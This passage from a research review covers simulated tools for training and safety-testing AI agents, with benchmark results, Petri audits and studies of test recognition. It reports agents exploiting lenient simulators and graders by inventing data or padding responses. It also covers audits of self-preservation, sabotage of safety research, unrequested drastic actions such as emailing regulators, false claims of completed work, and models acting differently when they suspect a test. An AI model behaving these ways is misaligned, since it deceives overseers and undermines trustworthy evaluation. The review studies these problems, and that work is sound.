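Agents did worse with GPT-4o's simulated tools, even though GPT-4o rarely returned errors. A simulator can be too lenient by accepting a faulty call, as ToolAlpaca's could when its format check was off. But it can also make a task harder than it really is, by rejecting a valid call or by returning a response that lacks what the agent needs next.

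An agent looking for a hotel in Houston might have to search for the city, get a location ID, and pass the ID to a second function that lists hotels. The agent gets stuck if the first response describes Houston but leaves out the ID, or if the second function doesn't recognize an invented ID. MirrorAPI isn't given earlier calls either, so it could make these mistakes too, but it had learned from real responses which fields the services usually return.

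The human comparison in StableToolBench could not have revealed this, because the annotators judged individual responses and never saw an agent try to use one in a later call. A description of Houston without an ID can look realistic, and may even read better than the real response.

*Gecko* reports a small test of the same problem. A model judge read records of agents' runs on a benchmark of multi-step tasks and decided whether each task had succeeded. It recognized 96.7% of the successes when the tool responses were real and 91.3% when they were simulated, so the simulated responses made it wrongly fail more successful runs. It recognized 87.5% of the failures in both cases.

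### Fifty calls to a workplace app

*MCP-Persona* measured both kinds of error directly, using 50 recorded interactions with 14 tools from Lark, a workplace collaboration app. Half of the calls had succeeded on the real service and half had failed.

A fair comparison required the simulator to start with the same data as the real service. If an agent adds an event to a calendar that doesn't exist in the simulation, the simulator will reject the call even if the simulator's logic is correct. The researchers therefore worked out what data had existed before each real call and loaded it into the simulator.

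The researchers compared two simulators. The baseline relied only on the tools' documentation. To build the other, people wrote valid calls, and a language model altered them to create invalid ones with wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range numbers or contradictory values. The researchers ran all the calls on live services and recorded the responses. A language model then used these responses to write Python code that imitated each tool, and this code handled calls in the simulation.

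| Simulator | Valid calls it rejected | Bad calls it accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 13 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 58% |
| Code based on recorded calls | 2 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 94% |

Half of the calls were valid, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and the baseline's 58% on 50 calls is not clearly better. It was wrong about 21 calls, but its errors partly cancelled out, so it accepted 20 calls in total, not far from the 25 that the real service accepted. A benchmark that compared only overall success rates would have made the baseline look much more faithful than it was.

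The code also matched the wording of the real responses more closely, with a BLEU score of 74 compared with 23 for the baseline. The baseline tended to return generic error messages, while the code reproduced Lark's own error codes, which an agent needs when it has to correct a call.

The test covers a single app, and the baseline had no examples of real responses, whereas StableToolBench's simulator often had them. If any of the 50 recorded calls were also used to write the code, 94% is too high an estimate for new calls. But the gap between the two simulators is too large to be due to chance.

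### The right message and the wrong record

A language model can also fail when it is given the tool's code. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models all the data stored in a system, the code of one of its tools, and a call to that tool. The models had to predict the tool's response and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the code to get the correct result. The test has 400 such calls from 167 artificial environments.

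The models got the stored data right at least 97% of the time when a call left it unchanged, but when a call required changes, they got all of them right only 10% to 23% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 22.7% of these calls, although it predicted the tool's response exactly in 75.7% of them.

For example, a sale of shares in a fund-management system might have to update the number of shares, the cash balance and the transaction log. A simulator could return the correct confirmation but leave the log unchanged, and the error wouldn't show up until the agent looked up the transaction. On calls that required at least three changes, four of the models still returned exactly the right message in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong.

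Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as wrong if a single value differed. Some values, such as the time a program ran, can't be predicted from the information the models had, so the scores understate how well the models followed the code. The main results are also for models with extended reasoning turned off. But unpredictable timestamps can't explain why many models predicted no changes for calls that should have made five or more.

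*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a much better result for a related task, simulating the services that a larger program depends on. When the model could use the service's source code, 93% of its responses passed every check, compared with 18% without the code. These checks covered only what was visible to the calling program. Liu and colleagues' models also did much better on visible responses than on stored data, so the two findings are compatible.

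Both results help explain why *MCP-Persona* did well with written code. Once a language model has turned a tool's behaviour into a program, it no longer has to predict each update. Any mistakes in the program remain, but they are consistent.

### Stronger models as simulators

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, compares newer models' simulated responses with those of real environments. Its test contains 2,170 points from recorded agent runs, covering tools, web search, programming and other computer tasks. At each point, a model reads the history and the agent's latest action, then predicts what the environment will return. GPT-5.2 compares the prediction with the real response and gives it separate ratings for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

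The grading rules require an exact match for the contents of a file that the agent has already written. Details that the simulator has no information about, such as the precise version of an installed program, times and process numbers, only have to be plausible. This seems fairer than requiring an exact match everywhere, and stricter than accepting anything that looks reasonable.

For tool calls through the Model Context Protocol, GPT-5.4 scored 70.1 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.9. These scores are average ratings, not percentages of correct responses. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, scored only 54.9, so a model with better general ability isn't necessarily a better simulator.

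Web search was much harder to simulate. No model scored above 38, not even the one the Qwen team trained specifically for simulation. Search results depend on facts and on pages that keep changing, and a model can't work out either from a tool's description. Three judges all found that the models were weakest on factual accuracy.

When the team used a judge's ratings to train its simulator, the model learned to add remarks to its responses about how well the operation had gone. This raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. Comparing responses with real ones did not fully prevent this, so the team added checks that a program could carry out.

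*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) used a model to judge simulated responses, without real responses for comparison. The judge rated 96.0% of 26,716 simulated responses from 1,000 successful agent runs as valid. It had access to the earlier calls, so it could detect contradictions that StableToolBench's annotators could not. When an agent read data that an earlier call should have changed, 88.7% of responses were rated valid.

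The plausibility and consistency figures are high, but an average run had nearly 27 calls, so a 4% error rate means about one invalid response per run. The figures also don't measure how often a valid response differed from what a real service would have returned.

### Replaying real responses

*Firefly* (2026) mostly avoids inventing responses by reusing recorded ones from real APIs. Its simulator first looks for an identical call in its records. If there isn't one, a language model examines the most similar calls and can return a recorded response if the difference is trivial, such as a search for "hotel" instead of "hotels". If the agent asked for something different from all of them, the simulator returns an error.

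An automatic check found that 78.9% of the responses agents received were byte-for-byte copies of real ones. An exact match is a much stricter standard than looking realistic, though a copied response may be out of date by the time an agent sees it.

The simulator can return an error for an unfamiliar call that the real service would have answered. *Firefly* builds its tasks from recorded calls, so the responses needed for the expected solution are always available. But an agent that finds a different valid solution may get one of these errors.

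## Does training on simulated tools help outside the simulation?

It usually does. Since 2025, several groups have trained agents on simulated tools and tested them on real ones, and most of the agents improved. In the few direct comparisons, training on simulated tools worked about as well as training on real ones when the simulator had the right data, and worse when the tool was unlike any the simulator had been trained on. But training on some simulated datasets, including ToolAlpaca's, made newer models worse.

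ToolAlpaca's test on real APIs covered only services that look up information. The later tests also require agents to change orders, calendars and shopping carts, and most of those agents were trained differently.

### Learning by trial and error

Tang and colleagues had their models imitate recorded conversations, so they needed the simulator only while producing the recordings. Most of the newer projects add reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task itself, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

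During training, the agent makes tool calls that have no recorded response, so something has to respond to each one. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GTM* that training can take millions of calls, while a search service may allow only 100 a minute. A language model can respond in place of the real tool, and a language model often grades the agent's attempts too.

Most of the projects below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

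Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s,

where R̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. If two of four attempts earn 1 and the other two earn 0, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Tasks therefore have to be hard enough for some attempts to fail but easy enough for others to succeed.

### Simulated and real practice compared

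Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, compared practice on simulated tools with practice on working ones. Their system, Simia, used OpenAI's o4-mini to simulate the tools and decide whether each attempt had succeeded. The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, practised in this simulation on office tasks that needed one application. A second copy of the agent practised in the OfficeBench benchmark, which has working applications. The researchers then tested the Simia-trained agent in OfficeBench on tasks that needed two or three applications.

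Ren and colleagues trained their own simulator, the Generalist Tool Model (GTM), on synthetic examples for more than 20,000 tools, including faulty calls with suitable error messages. GTM has only 1.5 billion parameters. They used it to train agents on three kinds of task and tested the search and retrieval agents with the actual tools.

The first two rows of the table come from Simia and the others from GTM. All scores are out of 100.

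| Test | Before | After simulated practice | After real practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, two applications | 57.8 | 64.7 | 60.8 |
| Office tasks, three applications | 27.3 | 34.5 | 28.6 |
| Web search | 32.8 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| Retrieval tool unfamiliar to the simulator | 21 | 34, then a collapse | 40 |
| Speeding up programs for graphics chips | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Simulated practice gave slightly better results on the office tasks. Most of the scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51 and 55, so the lead is about two tasks on one test and three on the other. Even the improvement over the starting model is only about four tasks on each test.

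Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages helped. OfficeBench returns short, fixed messages when an action fails, while in one example the simulator, o4-mini, explained that an event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent adjusted its plan. An agent can learn faster from such explanations, though it may get less practice at interpreting terse errors.

The simulator also had an unusual amount of information. The paper's abstract describes simulation without access to the actual test data, but the prompt for the OfficeBench simulator includes the data for the task. For customer-service tasks, the simulator had a reference conversation and reused its results where they fitted. ToolAlpaca's tool executor had nothing comparable. Simia is therefore better evidence that a language model can stand in for software when given the relevant data than that it can make up the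 data itself.

GTM had similar help in the search and retrieval experiments, where it received the correct answer to each question and generated its responses from that. A real search engine may fail to return the answer, so the simulated tool was probably easier to learn from. This could explain why the agent using it led by 38.1 points to 34.1 after 20 training steps, before the agent using real search overtook it.

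Each training step took 105 seconds with simulated search, compared with 661 with the real search service. Most of the speedup probably came from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests a minute, since a single simulated search still took about half as long as a real one.

For the retrieval test, in which the agent had to find passages in a collection of documents, Ren and colleagues removed all similar tools from GTM's training data. The agent improved for about 40 steps and then got much worse, which they attribute to accumulating errors. When they switched to the real tool after 30 steps, the agent did as well as one that had used the real tool throughout. This saved only about 15% of the time during the simulated stage.

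For the last test, Ren and colleagues trained the GTM simulator further to predict whether a program would compile, whether it would give the right result and how fast it would run. Simulated practice was 11 times faster, but the agent matched or beat the standard program's speed on 5% of tasks, compared with 8% after real practice.

Simia also produced conversations for models to imitate, as ToolAlpaca had. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote them, based on examples from existing datasets. With equal amounts of data, models trained on the new conversations did about as well on two sets of benchmarks as models trained on the originals, and did better on τ²-bench, the customer-service test with coded tools. With 90,000 conversations, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 36.9% to 58.9% on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks, above GPT-4o's 54.2%. Reinforcement learning added much less, raising the smaller Qwen3-8B from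 49.3% to 51.0%.

### Can a model improve by simulating its own environment?

When a strong model writes the training conversations, a small model may improve simply by copying it. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* can help check whether a stronger teacher is necessary. Its system, TRUSTEE, used Qwen3-8B for the whole environment, including the grading, and in one experiment the agent was also Qwen3-8B.

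The model in the environment had information that the agent lacked, such as the user's full goal and the calls the task should require. Hiding any of this information from the model reduced the benefit of training. The system also adjusted the difficulty as the agent improved, for example by adding tools, making requests vaguer or grading more strictly. Fixing the difficulty at its highest level removed most of the benefit.

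The tests included the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whose multi-turn section runs calls on coded tools. Qwen3-8B's score on that section rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. The scores imply that the section has 800 tasks, which would make this a gain of 52 successes, more than chance would easily produce. On τ²-bench, the model's scores correspond to an increase from 79 to 85 successes out of 278, which could well be chance.

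The project compared TRUSTEE with environments that other researchers had built as programs and databases, but not with real services. One of these environments, EnvScaler, raised Qwen3-8B to 44.5% on the same BFCL section and took 170 hours of training, compared with 30 for TRUSTEE. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, EnvScaler scored higher, at 38.8% against TRUSTEE's 35.6%. A full simulation can therefore compete with coded tools, but it isn't consistently better.

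### Imitation and practice on the same conversations

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether trial and error adds anything to imitation. They first taught a model the basics with 8,000 conversations. They then trained one copy to imitate 8,000 other, synthetic conversations and another to practise the same tasks with simulated tools.

The simulator covered more than 5,000 tools. If the agent made exactly the same call as in the original conversation, the simulator returned the stored response. Otherwise, a language model wrote a new response, using the conversation's other calls and responses as examples.

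GPT-5 turned each part of a conversation into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In one case, the payment on a van exceeded the user's $500 target, and one item asked whether the assistant had suggested something cheaper instead of going on to write a caption. The reward for a whole conversation was

R = (1/L) Σₜ Σ꜀ wₜ꜀ sₜ꜀,

where L is the number of turns, sₜ꜀ is 1 if the agent satisfied item c in turn t and 0 if it didn't, and the weights wₜ꜀ in each turn add up to 1. An agent could thus earn partial credit for a long task. If it failed an essential item, the conversation stopped, because the user's next message was fixed and might no longer make sense.

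| Test | Starting model | More imitation | Practice with simulated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18.6 | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 19.4 | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL, web search | 14.0 | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 55.3 | 68.2 |

Practice beat imitation on all four tests, none of which used CM2's simulator. This is strong evidence that the agent learned something that worked outside it. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the simulator with real tools, so we don't know how much better real tools would have been. The practice also took a lot of computing, 680 hours on 64 graphics processors.

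In a further experiment, they trained a stronger model on 5,000 conversations that used τ²-bench's airline and shop tools. Its average score rose from 32.0% to 41.4%. Its score on the telecom tasks, whose tools were not in the training data, rose from 22.4% to 37.0%. Training the model to imitate the same conversations raised the average by less than one point.

### What happened to models trained on ToolAlpaca's data

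Narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks. When the TRUSTEE researchers reran Simia's reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, the model's score on τ²-bench's airline tasks rose from 24% to 38%. But its telecom score fell from 15.8% to 3.5%, and its BFCL multi-turn score from 39.9% to 2.0%. As a rival group, they may not have found Simia's best settings, but a fall that large suggests the model lost general skills.

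*Simulate to Generalize*, from researchers at Apple, compares several synthetic datasets on the same seven Qwen models. In its own system, SimSAT, a language model invented 65 applications with 1,062 APIs, starting from a list of 12 fields. GLM-5.1, a large open-weight model, then solved the tasks and simulated the tools. The small models learned by imitating 13,506 of the resulting runs, without reinforcement learning.

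The two tests were OfficeBench and AppWorld, a set of nine working everyday applications in which an average task takes 45 calls. Neither benchmark's applications were in SimSAT's training data. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, including those for a version of SimSAT whose simulator couldn't see earlier calls.

| Test | Untrained | ToolAlpaca's data | SimSAT without memory | SimSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
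| AppWorld, normal | 25.2 | 24.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 15.4 | 15.7 | 45.1 | 65.4 |
| OfficeBench, two applications | 68.6 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 79.2 |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 46.4 | 0.2 | 50.4 | 60.0 |

Training on ToolAlpaca's data lowered the scores of all seven models on both OfficeBench tests, and of five of the seven on AppWorld's normal test, compared with the same models without extra training on tool data. The researchers suggest this is because ToolAlpaca's examples mostly involve looking things up, so they teach little about changing data. The examples are also very short, and they train models to imitate GPT-3.5, although a modern small model may already be better than GPT-3.5 at using tools.

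The result is consistent with the 2023 gains. Vicuna could barely use tools at first and had a lot to learn from GPT-3.5's examples. Newer models start with more skill, and training on short, simple conversations can damage it.

Some of SimSAT's lead may also come from the format of its examples. AppWorld requires agents to write Python code, while OfficeBench requires structured calls, and the researchers produced separate training examples for each. The other datasets may have given the models less practice with the right format. SimSAT's teacher, GLM-5.1, was also strong, scoring 86.5% on AppWorld's normal test.

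More varied training data also helped, as it had in ToolAlpaca's experiment with 10 and 400 tools. The researchers kept the number of training examples at 3,524 but drew them from more fields. Qwen3.5-9B's combined score on the two benchmarks rose from 62.5% with three fields to 67.7% with all 12.

### Keeping track of earlier calls

SimSAT's memory is a record of earlier calls and responses, which the simulator receives with each new call. In one example, an agent has to remove every item that costs more than $20 from a food-delivery cart. The simulator generates five items, and the agent removes the ribeye and the salmon. When the agent opens the cart again, the simulator returns the other three items and a total that is correct to the cent, including delivery and tax.

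In the simulator, ordinary code rejects calls with values that are missing or of the wrong type, and checks each response against the documented format. A language model then checks the response for contradictions with earlier calls and can send it back for correction.

SimSAT with memory did better than the version without it in all 28 comparisons (seven models on four tests). But on AppWorld's normal test, the version without memory gave Qwen3.5-9B about two-thirds of the gain it got from the version with memory. Many useful habits, such as reading documentation and passing the right values, don't depend on whether the simulated cart stays consistent.

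Long tasks produce long histories, so SimSAT includes only the earlier calls to the same application in its simulator's prompt. If an agent buys something in one application and checks the payment in another, the simulator may have no record of the purchase.

Stored responses, the second approach, make repeated attempts at the same task easier to compare, but they can hide changes, as ToolAlpaca's cache could. SynthAgent, another project in the Apple researchers' comparison, stores one response for each call within a task. Models trained on its data scored at most 14.7% on AppWorld's normal test, and the researchers say these fixed responses may be one reason. CM2 could have a similar problem when an agent departs from the original conversation and then repeats one of its calls.

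In the third approach, ordinary code updates a database, as in the benchmarks with coded tools. EnvScaler does this with code written by language models. Simia's office simulator was a partial version, because it had the task's starting data but still relied on the history to work out what had changed.

### Tests that stay inside the simulation

The studies above mostly test their agents outside the simulator. The agents' scores on coded or real tools improved, which suggests that they learned more than patterns specific to the simulator. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence because its evaluation doesn't clearly test agents outside the simulation.

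PhGPO records which sequences of tools have worked before and steers the agent towards them. During training, a simulator responds to the agent's calls with stored outputs or text from a language model. The agent earns half a point for choosing the same tool as a reference solution and another half when the simulator returns no error.

The evaluation compares the agent's sequence of tools with the reference. It also uses GPT-4o to judge whether the agent succeeded, based on the task, the calls and the final outputs. The paper describes no separate set of working tools for this stage, so the outputs apparently come from the same simulator.

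One of the three benchmarks is The Tool Decathlon, which normally uses real applications. With Qwen2.5-7B, PhGPO completed 20.3% of the tested tasks, as judged by GPT-4o, and the best competing method completed 18.9%. The researchers used only some of the benchmark's 108 tasks, so the difference is one or two tasks at most.

An evaluation like this can still be useful for comparing training methods, because all of them are tested on the same simulated tools, but it cannot show that the calls would succeed in the real applications. Liu and colleagues, who tested simulators against running code, call relying on labels written by language models a "circular validation problem". If the simulator wrongly accepts a call and the judge relies on the simulator's output, the evaluation will not reveal the mistake.

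### How an agent can exploit a lenient simulator

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward. Suppose an agent needs a customer number and makes one up. A lenient simulator returns a plausible customer record, the agent completes the order, and the grader marks the task as a success. The agent then becomes more likely to invent a number next time. A model trained on ToolAlpaca's recorded conversations could copy such a mistake, but it couldn't discover new ones during training.

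TRUSTEE's grader was lenient enough for this to be a risk. The researchers tested it on 410 attempts from a dataset with standard answers. It accepted 93% of the correct attempts, but 28% of the attempts it accepted were wrong according to a fixed scoring program. The true error rate may be lower, because the program was sometimes too strict. The researchers checked 20 of the attempts it had marked wrong by hand, and half were correct.

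The researchers also gave the agent a negative reward if it finished without calling any tool. They describe this rule as a way to keep training stable. It also prevents the agent from earning a reward by skipping the tools and giving the user a convincing answer.

Training can also fail without the agent appearing to take deliberate shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found that agents rewarded for individual steps improved faster at first than agents rewarded for whole conversations, but their training collapsed earlier. They blame random errors in the simulation and grading, which affect the agent more often when every step has its own reward. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether GTM's collapse on the retrieval tool had a similar cause or whether the agent had adapted to the simulator's mistakes.

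The clearest evidence of exploitation concerns a simulated user, not a simulated tool. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with two versions of the same user simulator, one with a low temperature, which makes a language model's replies more predictable, and one with a high temperature. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them sooner, but its performance got worse when other models played the user.

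The researchers conclude that the agent had learned to phrase its questions in ways that drew favourable replies from that particular simulator. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem. The problem was not visible in the training rewards, which were higher for the weaker agent.

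## Can simulated tools show whether an agent is safe?

Tests with simulated tools can expose harmful mistakes, but a good result is weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent can pass because the simulation omits a real hazard, or because the agent recognizes the test and behaves differently. An agent can also fail because a simulated tool responds unrealistically, even though it would not fail with the real service.

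Safety testers simulate tools because the behaviour they are looking for would do damage with real ones. If an agent sends a simulated bank transfer to the wrong person, nobody loses money. Testers can also write rare situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating such tests, each scenario specifies which tools look things up, which take safe or risky actions, and which could make the consequences worse. The tools record changes in memory but never contact a real service, run a system command or use real credentials.

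### ToolEmu

In 2023, Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, the first full test of agent safety with tools simulated by a language model. ToolAlpaca, whose first version appeared a few months earlier, also simulated tools this way. It is unclear whether they took the idea from ToolAlpaca or arrived at it independently.

According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 simulated 311 tools in 36 toolkits, and the benchmark had 144 test cases covering nine kinds of risk. The toolkits included a bank, a hospital records system, a smart lock and traffic control.

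The users in these cases mean no harm, but their requests leave out something important. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025), for example, a user wants to grant Alice Smith access for a delivery. If the agent doesn't check who that is, it could let the wrong person in.

ToolEmu also has an adversarial version of its simulator, which makes such mistakes more likely. It sets up each situation using notes on what the request leaves out and which actions would be risky. For the delivery request, it could put two people called Alice Smith in the user's contacts.

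A language model then grades the agent for safety and helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues write the two grades as

rˢ = Rˢ(u, τ) and rʰ = Rʰ(u, τ),

where u is the user's request and τ is the record of the agent's actions and the tools' responses. The grader has no outside source to check the responses against, so an impossible response can affect the grade as much as a realistic one.

Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu reported were real risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of reported failures that were wrong, not the share of safe runs that ToolEmu wrongly marked as failures. Neither figure measures how many real hazards ToolEmu missed.

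This success rate is still useful to a tester who plans to review the failures anyway, because a simulated test took about 15 minutes and a real test environment took about eight hours. It is less useful for estimating how often an agent would cause harm, particularly when the simulator is designed to cause mistakes.

Bonagiri and colleagues ran the adversarial version on 12 newer models, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. GPT-5 had the highest safety score, 1.78 out of 3, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.01. When the researchers told the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose to 2.22, while its helpfulness score barely changed.

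The researchers conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But every test case contained a hazard, so the experiment could not measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon a harmless request.

### Audits with an invented setting

ToolEmu's testers chose the tools in advance, but in Anthropic's open-source system *Petri* (2025), a language model called the auditor can invent them during the test. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, and the auditor then writes the agent's instructions, defines its tools, and supplies the user's messages and the tools' responses. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

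In one scenario, the auditor plays a partner at a wealth management firm who wants investment recommendations. The client files reveal that the firm will soon update the system to favour riskier investments, which earn it higher fees. The test is meant to show whether the agent tries to protect its original goals. Because the files and clients are simulated, no one's savings are at risk.

A model judge scores each conversation on 36 measures, including deception of the user and self-preservation. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each tested model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most measures.

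Anthropic considers the scores more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures, because the scores depend on which scenarios the testers include. The comparisons also depend on the judge, as GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models more favourable scores than the other judges did.

Developers have since begun using Petri to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built on it. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral.

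### Failures that come from the test

Anthropic also used Petri to study whether agents would report wrongdoing at fictional companies to outsiders without being asked. Some did, so the researchers tried removing the wrongdoing. In one version, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents said this was safe, but messages mentioned keeping it "under wraps". Agents still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often.

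Anthropic suggests that the agents were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a scandal. The failure still matters, because a real company's documents could contain similar hints. But a test with such a strong plot is a poor guide to how often agents would fail this way in an ordinary office.

The auditor can also make mistakes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused itself with the tested model about 10% of the time, and about 30% of its conversations contained at least one malformed tool call. Anthropic warns that an auditor may not be able to work out what complex software or a large calculation would return. If an agent does something strange after an impossible result, the simulator may be the cause.

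The judge sometimes flags an agent that has done nothing wrong. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants at an AI company. The judge flagged a small number of cases. People reviewed some of these and found that all the ones they reviewed were false alarms, mostly because the agent had a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best one.

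Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. They caution that their test could have missed a model that would sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it.

### Hazards that the agent overlooks

Making a test more realistic can also make it easier to pass. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote existing scenarios and added a second model that sends implausible steps back to the auditor before the agent sees them. With both changes, signs that Claude models had recognized a test fell by a median of 47.3%.

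Rates of misbehaviour mostly stayed about the same, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, the developers thought this was probably because the opportunity to misbehave now came later and among more routine material, and some agents missed or ignored it.

Agents overlook things in real work too, so the lower rate may be closer to what would happen in practice. But when an agent misses the opportunity, the test doesn't show what it would have done if it had noticed.

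### Can models tell a simulated test from real work?

Agents can usually tell that they are being tested if someone asks them, though not always because of the simulated tools. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of records, each with one from a Petri audit and one from real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the audit for real use. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

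In coding audits that gave agents an opportunity to cheat, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and program code. The judge then flagged audits as "too clean" less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think the latter increased because the auditor had a more complicated environment to track. A simulated tool that fails to preserve earlier changes can therefore reveal that the agent is being tested, as well as disrupt its task.

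Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the environment from that of the task. Their simulator recreated ordinary jobs that coworkers had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Models then tried to identify the simulated record in each pair. The best was right only 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. Yet the same models could tell the sabotage tests from real work, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Replacing the simulated tools with real ones would not have removed those clues.

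Kissane and colleagues had the same difficulty with a scenario in which an agent could prevent its own shutdown. Using real instructions and tool definitions left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

Souly and colleagues reply that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test, because agents will be just as suspicious if they meet the same tasks in real use. Some evidence supports this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. But the argument depends on the test and real use having the same mix of tasks, and safety tests often cover situations that agents have rarely met.

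Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured recognition more broadly, with 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Many of the tests were ordinary benchmarks without simulated tools. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each record, which gave it a score of

P = (v₁ + … + v_K) / K,

where K is the number of questions and v is 1 if the model's answer was "test" and 0 if it was "real use". The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would mean guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than that company's older models.

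These figures measure how well models recognize a test when a researcher asks them directly, but models may not consider the possibility unless asked. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so the real rate of recognition is probably between the rate measured by asking and the rate at which models mention it unprompted.

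### Do more realistic tests change the results?

Li and colleagues point out that results could be distorted in either direction if a model recognizes that it is in a simulation. The model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making audits more realistic. Before each of the auditor's steps, a copy of the tested model criticized the auditor's drafts and chose the version that looked most like real use. The table compares ordinary Petri audits with these refined ones on nearly 150 scenarios per model.

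| Tested model | Realism win rate, ordinary | Realism win rate, refined | Concerning behaviour after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Sonnet 4.6 often refused when the ordinary audits made the harm obvious, but it was more likely to go along when a plausible employer included the harm in routine work. In the refined audits, Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't, partly because those audits were longer and gave it more opportunities.

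GPT-5.5's problems in the ordinary audits came largely from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. In those audits, the agent saw clear evidence of wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down, and had nobody to turn to. The refined audits didn't create that situation, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

The ordinary audits therefore seem to have missed some problems in three of the models and exaggerated others in GPT-5.5. But the refined audits also put the agents in different situations, so recognizing the test may not have caused the difference. Some refined audits strayed from the behaviour they were meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5, although its improvement persisted in the audits that followed their instructions.

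Results from other audits are also mixed. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. But Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks, even though the realism win rate rose sevenfold.

More direct experiments haven't settled the question. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which voicing suspicion of a test had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. When other researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less suspicious, the models' behaviour also changed. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) identifies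 neurons involved in both suspicion and refusal, so changing them could affect refusals directly, regardless of whether the model suspects a test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues say that current models rarely appear to game tests. They therefore recommend that testers who mainly want to find as much misbehaviour as possible choose longer audits with more attempts over more realistic audits. Realism matters more if testers worry that a model is hiding its normal behaviour.

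### Starting from real work

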